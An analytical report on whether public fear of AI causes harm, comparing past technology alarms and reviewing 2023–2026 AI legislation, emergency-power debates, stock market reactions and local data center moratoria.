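Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills young children in poor countries. In 2000, scientists announced Golden Rice, genetically engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Greenpeace and other opponents of genetically modified crops campaigned against it, and governments were slow to approve it. In 2021, the Philippines became the first country to allow commercial planting, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

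The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India over a decade. They also estimated that a government could rationally keep waiting only if it perceived the risks as equivalent to at least $199 million a year.

Their estimate assumes that the rice was ready in the early 2000s. The first version contained little beta-carotene. A much better one followed in 2005, but breeders then had trouble producing varieties that yielded as much as ordinary rice. Opponents can't be responsible for time that breeders needed anyway. Nobody knows how many families would have eaten yellow rice. The life-years are a projection for a product that hardly anyone has used, while the costs in Japan and Germany came from closing reactors that were already supplying electricity.

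### Alarms that may have helped

#### The ozone layer

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which people used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying the sprays, and the United States banned most of them in 1978. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production.

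To estimate what the treaty achieved, researchers simulate a world where CFC production kept growing. In one NASA-led simulation, two thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that the treaty and its later amendments will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born by 2100. These figures probably somewhat overstate the alarm's value, because people would surely have cut back on CFCs as the damage became obvious.

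Manufacturers argued at first that the science was unproven and the chemicals hard to replace, but replacing them was easier than many had expected. Public fear helped the campaign against spray cans, but the treaty probably owed at least as much to the measurements over Antarctica and the prospect of good substitutes.

#### The year 2000

Pinker uses the computer repairs made before the year 2000 as an example of wasted money, partly because countries that did little had few problems. But those countries often depended less on old computers, and they benefited from software that American and European companies had already fixed. Some failures were serious. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

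His figure of $100 billion is close to the US Commerce Department's estimate of spending in the United States alone, and worldwide estimates were several times higher. No one has a good estimate of the damage this spending prevented. The main dispute is over which systems people had to repair in advance, such as a bank's, and which they could have fixed after a failure, such as a shop's cash register.

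#### Asilomar

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In 1974, leading researchers asked their colleagues to pause the riskiest experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to restart most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. The US government based its own guidelines on these rules in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as the danger began to look smaller than scientists had feared.

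The alarm over recombinant DNA probably didn't prevent an epidemic. James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, later regretted it. Defenders of the rules say they reassured the public and helped scientists avoid harsher laws. That is plausible but hard to prove, and Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the research for several months in 1976 anyway. The pause was short, and by 1978 scientists had used the technique to make human insulin in bacteria. The precautions agreed at Asilomar seem reasonable even though the alarm was false, because they did little to hold back research and nobody knew beforehand how small the danger was.

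### Why a prevented disaster can look like a false alarm

If a precaution works, nothing happens, just as if the danger had never existed. Afterwards, people can see what the precaution cost but not the disaster it prevented, so they may decide they wasted their money.

Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and they take a precaution that would stop it nine times out of ten. If no disaster follows, they should lower their estimate only to about 18%, because they would probably have seen no disaster even if the danger was real. If they had taken no precaution and still seen no disaster, they could lower it to zero, provided that a real danger would certainly have struck by then.

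This reasoning can also defend a useless precaution. Someone who burns incense to keep tigers out of London can cite the absence of tigers as proof that it works. To tell useful precautions from useless ones, people need more evidence than the absence of a disaster. They can look at places that took no precautions, as Pinker does for the Y2K bug, or look for early damage, such as the thinning ozone over Antarctica. They can also relax the rules gradually and see what happens, as the US government did with genetic engineering.

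The harm that precautions cause is often just as hard to see. If someone dies of heatstroke because of a campaign to save electricity, the death certificate won't list the campaign. This is why researchers have to estimate how many people died in both kinds of case, and why the estimates vary so much.

| Case | Response to the fear | Estimated effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying after September 11 | Driving instead | About 1,600 to 2,300 US deaths | How many of the dead would have flown |
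| Fukushima evacuation | Leaving quickly, and long-term relocation | Up to 2,350 deaths | How many were due to the tsunami, and what staying would have done |
| Japan's reactor shutdown | Using less heating and air conditioning | About 7,710 deaths a year from energy-saving campaigns, plus some from higher prices | Whether the two estimates overlap, and how much was due to fear |
| Germany's phase-out | Closing reactors early | €3 billion to €8 billion a year | When the reactors would have closed anyway |
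| Golden Rice | Opposition and slow approval | 1.4 million years of life lost in India over a decade | Whether the rice was ready |
| Ozone layer | Banning CFCs | About 2.3 million US deaths prevented | How long production would have kept growing |
| Year 2000 | Repairing computers in advance | Unknown damage prevented | How much could have waited |
| Asilomar | A short pause, then safety rules | Probably no epidemic prevented | Whether the rules headed off harsher laws |

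### How far the cases carry over to AI

In most of the cases where fear did harm, people could measure the danger and knew what they were giving up. There were decades of statistics on plane crashes, and researchers could estimate the danger of radiation from studies of atomic bomb survivors. The flights and reactors that people gave up were already useful. With advanced AI, specialists disagree about both the danger and the benefit. Today's AI is already useful, so economists could estimate what a ban on it would cost. But the benefit of a system that nobody has built is harder to estimate, as it was with Golden Rice, because it depends on whether the system would work as promised and who would use it.

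These cases show that a fear response can kill thousands of people even when everyone involved is trying to be safe, but not that it can cause a catastrophe on the scale of extinction. The deaths in Japan were terrible, but the country could restart its reactors and has restarted some. Anyone arguing that fear of AI could cause an extinction-scale catastrophe would need to show that it could lead to a response people couldn't reverse.

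As with earlier technologies, the effects of rejecting AI depend on what people do instead, so they can't be judged from the level of fear alone. If a hospital refuses to use an AI system that reads X-rays, the harm depends on whether it has enough radiologists. If one company stops developing a powerful model, the effect depends partly on whether a less careful company takes its place.

Asilomar worked partly because a fairly small group of scientists could agree on rules and test the danger in secure laboratories before relaxing them. Pausing AI development this way would be harder, because AI companies have far more money at stake than those scientists did, and testing whether people can control a superintelligence might itself be dangerous. The Fukushima nursing homes may offer a more useful lesson, which is to prepare precautions before they are urgently needed.

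Writers usually pick the cases that suit them. The Cato Institute, which favors limited government, publicized the deaths from Japan's electricity prices, and people who want limits on AI are more likely to bring up the ozone layer. Lists of past panics also tend to leave out dangers such as asbestos and leaded gasoline, which people feared too little for decades despite early warnings.

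## Restrictive laws and emergency powers

Much of the harm in those earlier cases came from government decisions, such as closing reactors or delaying a crop. People who think fear of AI is dangerous therefore pay close attention to law. They usually argue that an alarm makes the public demand action, and that legislators who want to look decisive quickly pass a broad law. The law, they say, remains after the alarm fades because hardly anyone has a reason to work for its repeal.

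An article in the Winter 2025 issue of New Humanist, a British magazine, makes this argument about AI. It also warns that fear of extinction could lead democracies to adopt emergency powers and eventually to tyranny, a much larger claim that needs separate evidence.

### The precautionary principle

Laws against unproven dangers usually rest on the precautionary principle, which comes in mild and strict versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. A group of environmentalists went further in 1998 and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out a risky activity. Under the strict version, a company couldn't release an AI system until it had shown the system was safe.

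In his 2005 book *Laws of Fear*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticized the strict version of the precautionary principle. He argued that restrictions usually create risks too, so the principle forbids them as well as the activities they target. Germany's reactor closures, for example, removed the risk of a meltdown but added deaths from coal smoke. In Sunstein's view, the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. People who fear superintelligence will apply it to AI companies, but those who fear cancer could equally apply it to a law that delays AI-designed medicines.

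But in the same book, Sunstein also proposes an "anti-catastrophe principle" for cases in which the worst outcome is terrible and nobody can say how likely it is. Under this principle, governments should guard against the worst case, as long as they also count the costs and dangers of doing so. That fits the dispute over extinction from AI quite well, so critics of AI laws who cite only his objection leave out this part of his argument.

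In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states have a duty under international law to take precautions against AI, even though scientists disagree about whether it threatens human survival. They reason that people couldn't undo a loss of control, and that proof might come too late. They concede that lawyers still dispute exactly what the precautionary principle requires, which makes it hard to derive a firm legal duty from it. Druzin had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, so he isn't a neutral judge.

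Irreversibility strengthens the case for precaution. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new AI system has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and that releasing it would bring 100 of benefit if it is safe and 1,000 of damage if it isn't. Releasing it now has an expected value of 45 (95 of benefit minus 50 of damage), which is better than abandoning it. But if a year's delay reduces the expected value by 5, and testing during that year would show whether the system is dangerous, waiting has an expected value of 90 (95 minus 5). If nobody learns anything during the year, the delay just loses 5. The example favors temporary limits combined with testing over permanent ones.

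### What the alarms led to

The first wave of alarm about AI, in 2023, led California's legislature to pass SB 1047 in 2024, though the bill did not become law. It was meant to prevent AI catastrophes and covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed the ability to shut such a model down completely, and would have had to guard against harms like mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Druzin and colleagues quote an official analysis that described the models covered by the bill as so advanced that they are "not yet known to exist". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that the bill would make developers "engage in speculative fiction".

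According to New Humanist, four in five Americans supported SB 1047, but OpenAI and others lobbied hard against it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it targeted the largest and most expensive models even when their use wasn't risky, and ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. Most supporters had probably never heard of the bill until a pollster described it to them, so vetoing it carried little political risk.

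Fear of extinction had little to do with the European Union's broad AI law, the AI Act. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT came out, and it entered into force in August 2024. Lawmakers added most of the rules on general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release, so the alarm of 2023 may have influenced those rules. Even so, Druzin and colleagues complain that the act doesn't directly address extinction. It mostly regulates particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and bans a few others.

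American states have been the most active. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reports that state lawmakers are looking at how chatbots treat children, how employers use AI, and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Governors vetoed or derailed earlier, broader bills, including some that would have held developers responsible for biased systems, and lawmakers returned with narrower ones. This suggests that panic is not driving the lawmakers, because panic would probably have led them to broaden their bills as public worry grew.

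Fear of catastrophe most plausibly produced three of the state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei described them as transparency legislation. SB 53, for example, makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't stop them from building anything.

Congress did even less after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as "slamming into political intransigence in Washington". House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI companies were responsible for making their products safe. Saunders (2026) notes in *AIPolitics 29* that the AI bill due for a House vote that week was about who pays for electrical substations. VandeHei and Allen (2026) found in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that eleven weeks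 after Amodei's call for a slowdown, there were no new laws, only a voluntary agreement the companies had signed at the White House to police themselves.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which may yet turn public alarm about AI into law. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Senate Democrats are preparing comprehensive AI legislation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects members to push for heavy-handed rules but points out that any bill will have to survive a presidential veto.

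So far, the federal government has put more effort into removing state AI laws than into passing its own. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1. That December, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) objected that a president can't block state laws by executive order. In June 2026 members of both parties proposed a federal framework that would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Not everyone who defends the state laws is afraid of AI catastrophe. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC, a privacy group, has been one of the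 most persistent opponents of these federal efforts.

### Whether the laws bind and last

A law can do little harm or good if companies can ignore it. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with billions in revenue. The EU can impose much larger fines, but its rules are unclear. Makers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI also hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about what counts as a reportable incident may be part of the reason.

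New Humanist warns that "[p]anics fade, but laws linger", and criticizes the AI Act for having periodic reviews but no expiry date. Yet governments have already moved to revoke or delay several AI rules. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and Trump revoked it fifteen months later. Colorado passed a law against AI discrimination in 2024 and postponed it before it took effect. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The rules for uses such as screening job applicants could be delayed from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to as late as August 2028.

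Some of the world's richest companies have a strong interest in weakening AI rules, so the usual explanation for why bad laws survive, that nobody cares enough to repeal them, doesn't fit AI. New Humanist itself cites an investigation by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that industry pressure had diluted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

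### What the laws cost

There is very little direct evidence on the cost of AI laws, because most are new and those meant to prevent catastrophe apply to only a few companies. In CSIS's *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, James Lewis argues that governments underestimate how easily they can stifle innovation when they regulate predicted harms instead of actual ones. He blames European digital regulation for slow growth in France and Germany, which he puts at a quarter of the American and Chinese rate. That figure can't be right for both countries, because China grew several times as fast as the United States. Europe also has an aging population and expensive energy, and Lewis cites no study that separates their effects from those of regulation.

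Research on the GDPR, the European privacy law that took effect in 2018, gives better evidence for his general point. The economist Rebecca Janssen and her colleagues estimated that the law led about a third of the apps in Google's store to disappear and halved the number of new apps. Many of the lost apps had few users, however, and the estimate doesn't count any gains in privacy. The GDPR also applies to almost any business that handles personal data, while SB 53 applies to a handful of very large developers. The GDPR is therefore a better guide to the harm a broad AI law might do than to the harm done by existing laws meant to prevent catastrophe.

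### Who gains from rules written in alarm

Regulatory capture occurs when regulated companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Suppose complying with a new law costs any AI company $10 million a year. A company with $50 billion in annual sales would spend 0.02% of its revenue, while a startup with $20 million in sales would spend half. The large company might support the law because it burdens smaller competitors, even if it did not improve safety.

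Large technology suppliers gained some advantage over small ones after the GDPR. Garrett Johnson and his colleagues found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers a week after the law took effect. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which made the market about 17% more concentrated and increased the relative shares of Google and Facebook.

Public alarm makes regulatory capture easier because legislators in a hurry need expert help, and many of the experts on advanced AI work for the leading companies. A company can also suggest that the law require the company's existing practices, so that only its rivals have to change.

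#### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a federal law on the most advanced AI models:

- Companies would assess the risks of each model, including models they use only internally.
- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and the government could block a release or even a training run.
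- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies, much as bank examiners do.
- Companies would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to develop the next one.
- An agency would hold back models that became too capable for their safeguards.

Parekh thinks the powers to block models amount to "something close to a license to train", even when there is no imminent danger. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" and wants a defined process for blocking models so that officials can't do it arbitrarily or in secret.

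Public fear probably didn't produce this plan, though it could help it pass. Amodei was already asking for mandatory testing in June, three months before Coxon resigned, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, Amodei explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he was calling for a slowdown partly because AI had advanced so fast since the summer.

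David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture". In a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, he wrote that its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The plan's effect on small companies would depend on which models a law covered. Exempting small models would protect startups, but some dangerous systems might escape the rules. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and modify.

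Some of the plan looks convenient for Anthropic, which has already taken voluntary steps toward all five elements. An honest company would also try its own proposals first, so this doesn't show that Amodei is insincere. His positions on state law and liability are more telling. A company seeking protection would probably want one lenient federal law that overrode the states and shielded it from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei arguing that states should mostly be free to go further and that obeying the law shouldn't protect AI companies from liability. Those positions would be costly for Anthropic if legislators adopted them.

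The charge of capture, even if correct, doesn't show that governments should leave AI alone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the AI race and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation but doesn't want to leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Saunders reports that Sacks answered Amodei's September essay by telling the companies to slow down without asking anyone's permission. If the worry is that large AI companies will write rules to suit themselves, self-regulation gives them more power to do so.

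### Could fear of extinction lead to authoritarian rule?

Peter Thiel, an investor in AI companies, thinks fear of AI could lead people to accept a worldwide authority, which would be far worse than clumsy laws. In a 2025 interview with the New York Times, he gave a religious version of the argument, in which the Antichrist takes over the world by talking constantly about Armageddon. In secular terms, the argument is roughly that if AI could kill everyone, almost any measure to prevent it seems justified. Because dangerous AI stopped in one country could still be built in another, people would accept an authority that could watch what anyone in the world did with a computer. That authority would have no rivals and might never give up its power.

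Thiel was criticizing a 2024 report by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They suggested that governments could oversee AI by tracking the specialized chips needed to train advanced models. Only a few companies make these chips, and training an advanced model takes huge numbers of them, so they are easier to track than software. According to New Humanist, Thiel called the report a blueprint for totalitarianism that could lead to the monitoring of every keystroke on every computer.

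Sastry and colleagues had already acknowledged much of the danger in their report, warning that governing computing power carelessly could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". They therefore recommended excluding ordinary computers and small AI projects, protecting privacy, and reviewing the controls regularly. Counting chips in a few hundred large data centers is very different from monitoring what everyone types. International inspectors have monitored uranium for decades without creating a world dictatorship.

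But the amount of uranium in a bomb hardly changes, while better software keeps reducing the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability. This difference helps Thiel's argument. If the number of chips halved every year, a model that needed 100,000 today would need about 100 in ten years. Inspectors would then have to watch far more places, and limits that began with the largest data centers could spread to university laboratories and small businesses. Anyone who wants permanent controls on computing power should explain what would happen at that stage. A permanent ban on superintelligence would face the same problem.

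Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to police forces, armies and intelligence agencies. This financial interest doesn't refute his argument, but it is awkward for him because governments could use advanced AI to control their citizens even without public alarm about extinction. Leaving AI unregulated might therefore lead to tyranny too, and Thiel would need to show that regulation makes tyranny more likely.

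An article in New Humanist argues that some AI safety advocates treat preventing extinction as a sacred duty, which makes them unwilling to weigh costs. In a panic, experts could dismiss public debate and court review as luxuries. The article cites a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called for expert agencies "with the authority to act swiftly". It also notes that the British and American AI safety institutes began without an act of Parliament or Congress. This is a fair concern about how governments create such bodies, but when the article was published the institutes had no emergency powers and could only make recommendations.

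### What happened to other emergency powers

The headline of Lind's *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026) compares alarm about AI to the pandemic. Governments restricted people's freedom on a huge scale during Covid-19, but the virus was also killing people by the thousand. The comparison is therefore more useful for showing what happens to emergency powers than for judging whether fear of AI is excessive.

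| Law | How quickly it passed | Built-in expiry | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Patriot Act, 2001 | Within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks | Some surveillance powers, after four years | Congress made most of them permanent; the last temporary ones lapsed in 2020 |
| UK Coronavirus Act, 2020 | Six days | Two years, with a vote every six months | Most temporary powers ended on time |
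| Hungary's coronavirus law, 2020 | Ten days | None | Parliament repealed it within three months, but the government declared new emergencies and was still issuing emergency decrees in 2025 |

All three legislatures acted quickly, but only Britain gave up most of its emergency powers on schedule. An expiry date seems to have helped there, though Congress made surveillance powers permanent even though they had been set to expire. Expiry dates may work best when the public can see that an emergency is over. The end of a lockdown was obvious, but most people affected by secret surveillance didn't know about it, and the threat of terrorism never clearly ended.

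Fear of AI resembles fear of terrorism more than fear of Covid, because there may never be a day when everyone agrees that the danger has passed. A government could therefore keep renewing its emergency powers. And if controls applied only to a few AI companies, most voters wouldn't notice them. Sunstein argues in *Laws of Fear* that governments are more likely to go too far when a restriction falls on a small group, because the majority doesn't bear the burden. But he was concerned about minorities with little political influence, and large AI companies can afford lawyers and lobbyists.

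Amanda Edgell and her colleagues studied how 144 countries responded to Covid-19 in 2020. They found no sign that governments violating democratic standards had fewer deaths. This suggests that emergency responses don't have to be authoritarian to work, although a fast-moving AI disaster might leave less time for debate than a pandemic.

### Acting before a disaster

Lind argues that rushed regulation is bad and that existing laws, with some changes, can handle the dangers of AI. He presents Lina Khan, who enforced antitrust law under President Biden, as an ally because she had written that AI companies are not exempt from existing laws. But the post he quotes continues, "We can and must pursue any new efforts alongside enforcing existing laws." Existing law also works largely by punishing companies after they do harm. This gives them a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but a court couldn't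 compensate anyone after human extinction.

Waiting to regulate AI could also produce the kind of law that critics of fear want to avoid. Congress passed the Patriot Act soon after the September 11 attacks killed thousands of people. If an AI system caused a disaster on that scale, a frightened Congress might pass much harsher measures than Amodei's plan, with much less debate. New Humanist warns against panic, but it also warns that if rules are too weak, frustrated people may turn to more extreme measures.

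This argument works only if the early rules make a disaster less likely or give officials a sensible way to respond to one. Otherwise a country could end up with the burdens of both the early law and a harsh later one. Publishing safety plans, as SB 53 requires, may not prevent much. But a law that already set out who could halt a dangerous model, on what evidence and for how long, would give legislators less reason to create new powers in a crisis.

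Some people worried about extinction think modest rules are not enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very low would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. Controls that last for years across several countries are harder to keep in check than a 90-day wait.

Three safeguards would address much of what Thiel and New Humanist fear from either kind of control. A narrow definition of the models a law covers would keep officials away from ordinary computers. Courts could overturn decisions that went beyond the law, as the US Supreme Court did in November 2020 when it blocked New York's pandemic limits on attendance at religious services. An expiry date would force legislators to defend the law again once they knew more about the danger. None of these would restrain a government that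 had stopped obeying its courts. The safeguards could also make a law less effective, because a company might delay a shutdown order with appeals or wait for the law to expire. A legislature could reduce that problem by letting officials halt a model immediately but requiring a judge to approve the order within days.

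## Effects on investment, construction and use

Fear of AI can slow the technology even if Congress does not act. Investors can sell their shares, towns can refuse to host data centers, and patients and office workers can decline to use AI. But investment, construction and use have all grown very fast since 2023, so the harm would mostly be additional growth that fear prevented, which nobody can observe directly.

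### Share prices in February 2026

Early in February 2026, the AI executive Matt Shumer published an essay on X telling white-collar workers to be afraid. He compared the moment to February 2020, when the pandemic was approaching and few Americans were ready for it. Fortune (2026) reported that the essay had 85 million views. On 22 February, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm with a popular newsletter, published a 7,000-word scenario written as if in June 2028. In it, AI agents have replaced huge numbers of office workers, who stop spending, and the damage spreads through the financial system.

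The next day, the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell by more than 800 points, and only 27% of stocks rose. The index stood near 50,000 that month, so 800 points was only about 1.6%. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, noted that many companies named in the scenario did much worse than the market. IBM fell 13%, and the software firms Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each fell more than 9%.

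Commentators disagreed about the cause of the market dip. DePorre (2026) mainly blamed Citrini's report, even though the report said plainly that it wasn't a prediction. According to TheStreet Pro, the financial media spent most of the day blaming President Trump's efforts to save his tariffs, though its columnist thought fear of AI was the bigger cause. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) said the dip may have been the first "partly caused by a self-published work of ...".

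Economists usually try to separate such causes with an event study. They estimate how closely a share normally follows the market, use that to predict its move on the day, and treat the rest as the effect of news about the company. Suppose a software company's shares usually move 1.2 times as far as the market. If the market falls 1.5%, they should fall 1.8%, so a 9% fall leaves 7.2 percentage points to explain. News about tariffs would account for much of the 1.8% but probably not the other 7.2 points. But the method can't separate the effects of two pieces of news about one company on the same day. This is a problem in IBM's case because Anthropic had just advertised its coding tool as a way to modernize programs in COBOL, an old language that many banks use on IBM machines.

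Whatever the cause, investors were selling shares in companies that AI might replace, not refusing to fund AI. Someone who believed Citrini's scenario had good reason to buy shares in the companies building AI. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported a rebuttal from one of Wall Street's largest trading firms four days after the scenario came out. The Dow later climbed above 54,000.

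### Investment after the September alarm

Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 was a better test, because it made extinction front-page news for weeks, and investment continued. On 19 October, *Datacenters 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) counted $1.3 trillion of data center leases signed since the start of the year. A month later, Anthropic, Coxon's former employer, raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Its shares rose 17% on their first day, fell below the offer price within a week, and were about 45% above it by 4 December.

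Share prices did fall that autumn. *Stock market 'corrects'* (Bruce, 2026) reported the Dow at 48,147 on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, which was 11% below its high. Bruce, who writes a personal newsletter and isn't a financial specialist, attributed the fall to worry about whether AI investments will pay off. Someone with that worry thinks AI may be less useful than its builders hope, which is nearly the opposite of fearing it will take everyone's job.

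Investment in generative AI also soared during the earlier wave of alarm, in 2023, though it might have grown even faster if people had been less alarmed.

The companies with the biggest data centers are spending so much that a small effect of public fear would be hard to detect. In April, TechInsights' *Made in China, Fueled by the Gulf* (2026) put their data center investment for the year at nearly $700 billion. *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1*, from the cooling company Iceotope, later put all their capital spending at $785 billion. If fear had reduced spending by 3%, the loss would be over $20 billion but still smaller than the gap between the two estimates.

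### How much construction local opposition has stopped

Opposition to data centers has had much clearer effects. Many towns and counties have adopted moratoria, or temporary bans on new projects or permits. Opponents can also stop a project without a moratorium, for example by persuading a council to refuse rezoning. Several organizations count these events, but they differ in what they include.

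Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, counts projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its *Q1 2026* covers January to March, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives Data Center Watch's figures for April to June. Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026) reports the firm Relae's count of stopped projects, and McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives the value of the planned investment halted in the third quarter. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) adds up cancellations using public records and financial information.

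*Data Center Referenda Expose Rift Between Local Voters and Federal Policy* (Hunter, 2026) takes its data on moratoria from a database by the DIGS Lab at the University of Virginia, whose researchers review the local measures themselves. SemiAnalysis, which sells forecasts of data center construction, checked project by project what the moratoria would delay. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports the result in gigawatts, the industry's unit for a data center's power supply. One gigawatt can power about a million American homes.

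| Count | Period (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Projects blocked or delayed (Data Center Watch) | January–March | At least 75, worth about $130 billion |
| Projects blocked or delayed (TechSpot) | April–June | 45, worth $68 billion |
| Projects stopped (Johnson; value from McLaren) | July–September | 16, worth $64 billion |
| Value of cancelled projects (Heatmap) | January to early October | Over $260 billion |
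| Local moratoria in force (Hunter) | Early November | Over 300, in 45 states |
| Capacity that moratoria will probably delay (Tom's Hardware) | October | 2.3 of 21 gigawatts in the affected areas, at three projects |

The drop from 75 projects to 16 over the year probably reflects a stricter definition, since Relae's cancellations doubled in the third quarter. The moratorium counts vary just as much. In August, the newsletter Interconnected listed 183 active moratoriums on its dashboard, while Tom's Hardware's *AI data center bans surge past 500 nationwide* gave a total more than twice as high. Anyone quoting a number should say what it includes.

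Over 300 moratoria will probably delay only three projects because most of the bans, as Tom's Hardware put it, miss "the site, the permit, or the timeline". A town may ban data centers where nobody planned to build one. In other places, the developer already has its permit or won't need one until the ban ends. The 2.3 gigawatts is also small next to the 38 that SemiAnalysis expects to start operating in 2027. The firm's customers include investors in the boom, but other sources also report continued growth. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported that data center additions reached a record in 2025 and were on track to beat it in 2026. In October, Industrial Info Resources' *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* described bans and cancellations as real but "not the whole story".

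Opposition doesn't cause every datacenter delay. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros, 2026) traces the popular claim in its title to a Bloomberg article about the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts.

The bigger threat is to construction planned for 2028. The estimate of 2.3 gigawatts leaves out Texas, where the state environmental agency stopped issuing permits to data centers on 21 September. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, expect Texas to provide close to 30% of US capacity added in 2028, and most of that national total isn't yet under construction. They thought the freeze would do little damage if permitting restarted in December, but could last close to a year if it continued until new state rules took effect.

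The dollar totals are also a poor measure of what society loses. When a $1 billion data center is cancelled, society loses the amount by which the project's benefits would have exceeded its costs, not the $1 billion, which the investors still have. That amount could be large, small or negative. Some of the projects may never have had the funding to go ahead, and others will move. Iceotope argues that capital "relocates" when a community refuses it, but the company sells cooling equipment and has an interest in that being true.

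### Whether the opponents fear AI

Most opponents of data centers give reasons that would apply to any large, noisy building that uses a lot of water. The DIGS Lab found that where residents' concerns prompted a moratorium, most of the stated reasons were about utility rates, water use or higher costs. Hunter also cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71% of American adults opposed an AI data center in their area. Those opposed most often mentioned its use of resources such as water and energy, followed by quality of life, utility bills and pollution, particularly noise.

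In November, voters in two Kansas communities prohibited data centers and certain battery storage systems in the same measures. *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) surveys local bans on data centers together with bans on renewable energy and batteries. Fear of AI doesn't explain opposition to batteries, so the common cause is more likely to be dislike of big industrial projects.

The timing also fits poorly with fear of extinction. The DIGS Lab reviewed 73 moratoria that local governments passed in June, 66 from July and 57 from August, but only 28 from September, the month Coxon resigned. Councils need time to act, so some effect could have come later. Voter opposition was still strong in November. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood 2026) reports that voters had decided 47 local measures by the day after the election, 46 of them in favor of tighter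 controls.

The reasons people state are not always their only ones, though. A council can defend a ban in court more easily by citing its water supply than by citing human extinction, so an official who feared AI would still have a reason to talk about water. Iceotope says towns have rejected plans that included noise limits and cooling systems that reuse water. Residents may really be objecting to AI, or they may just not believe the developer.

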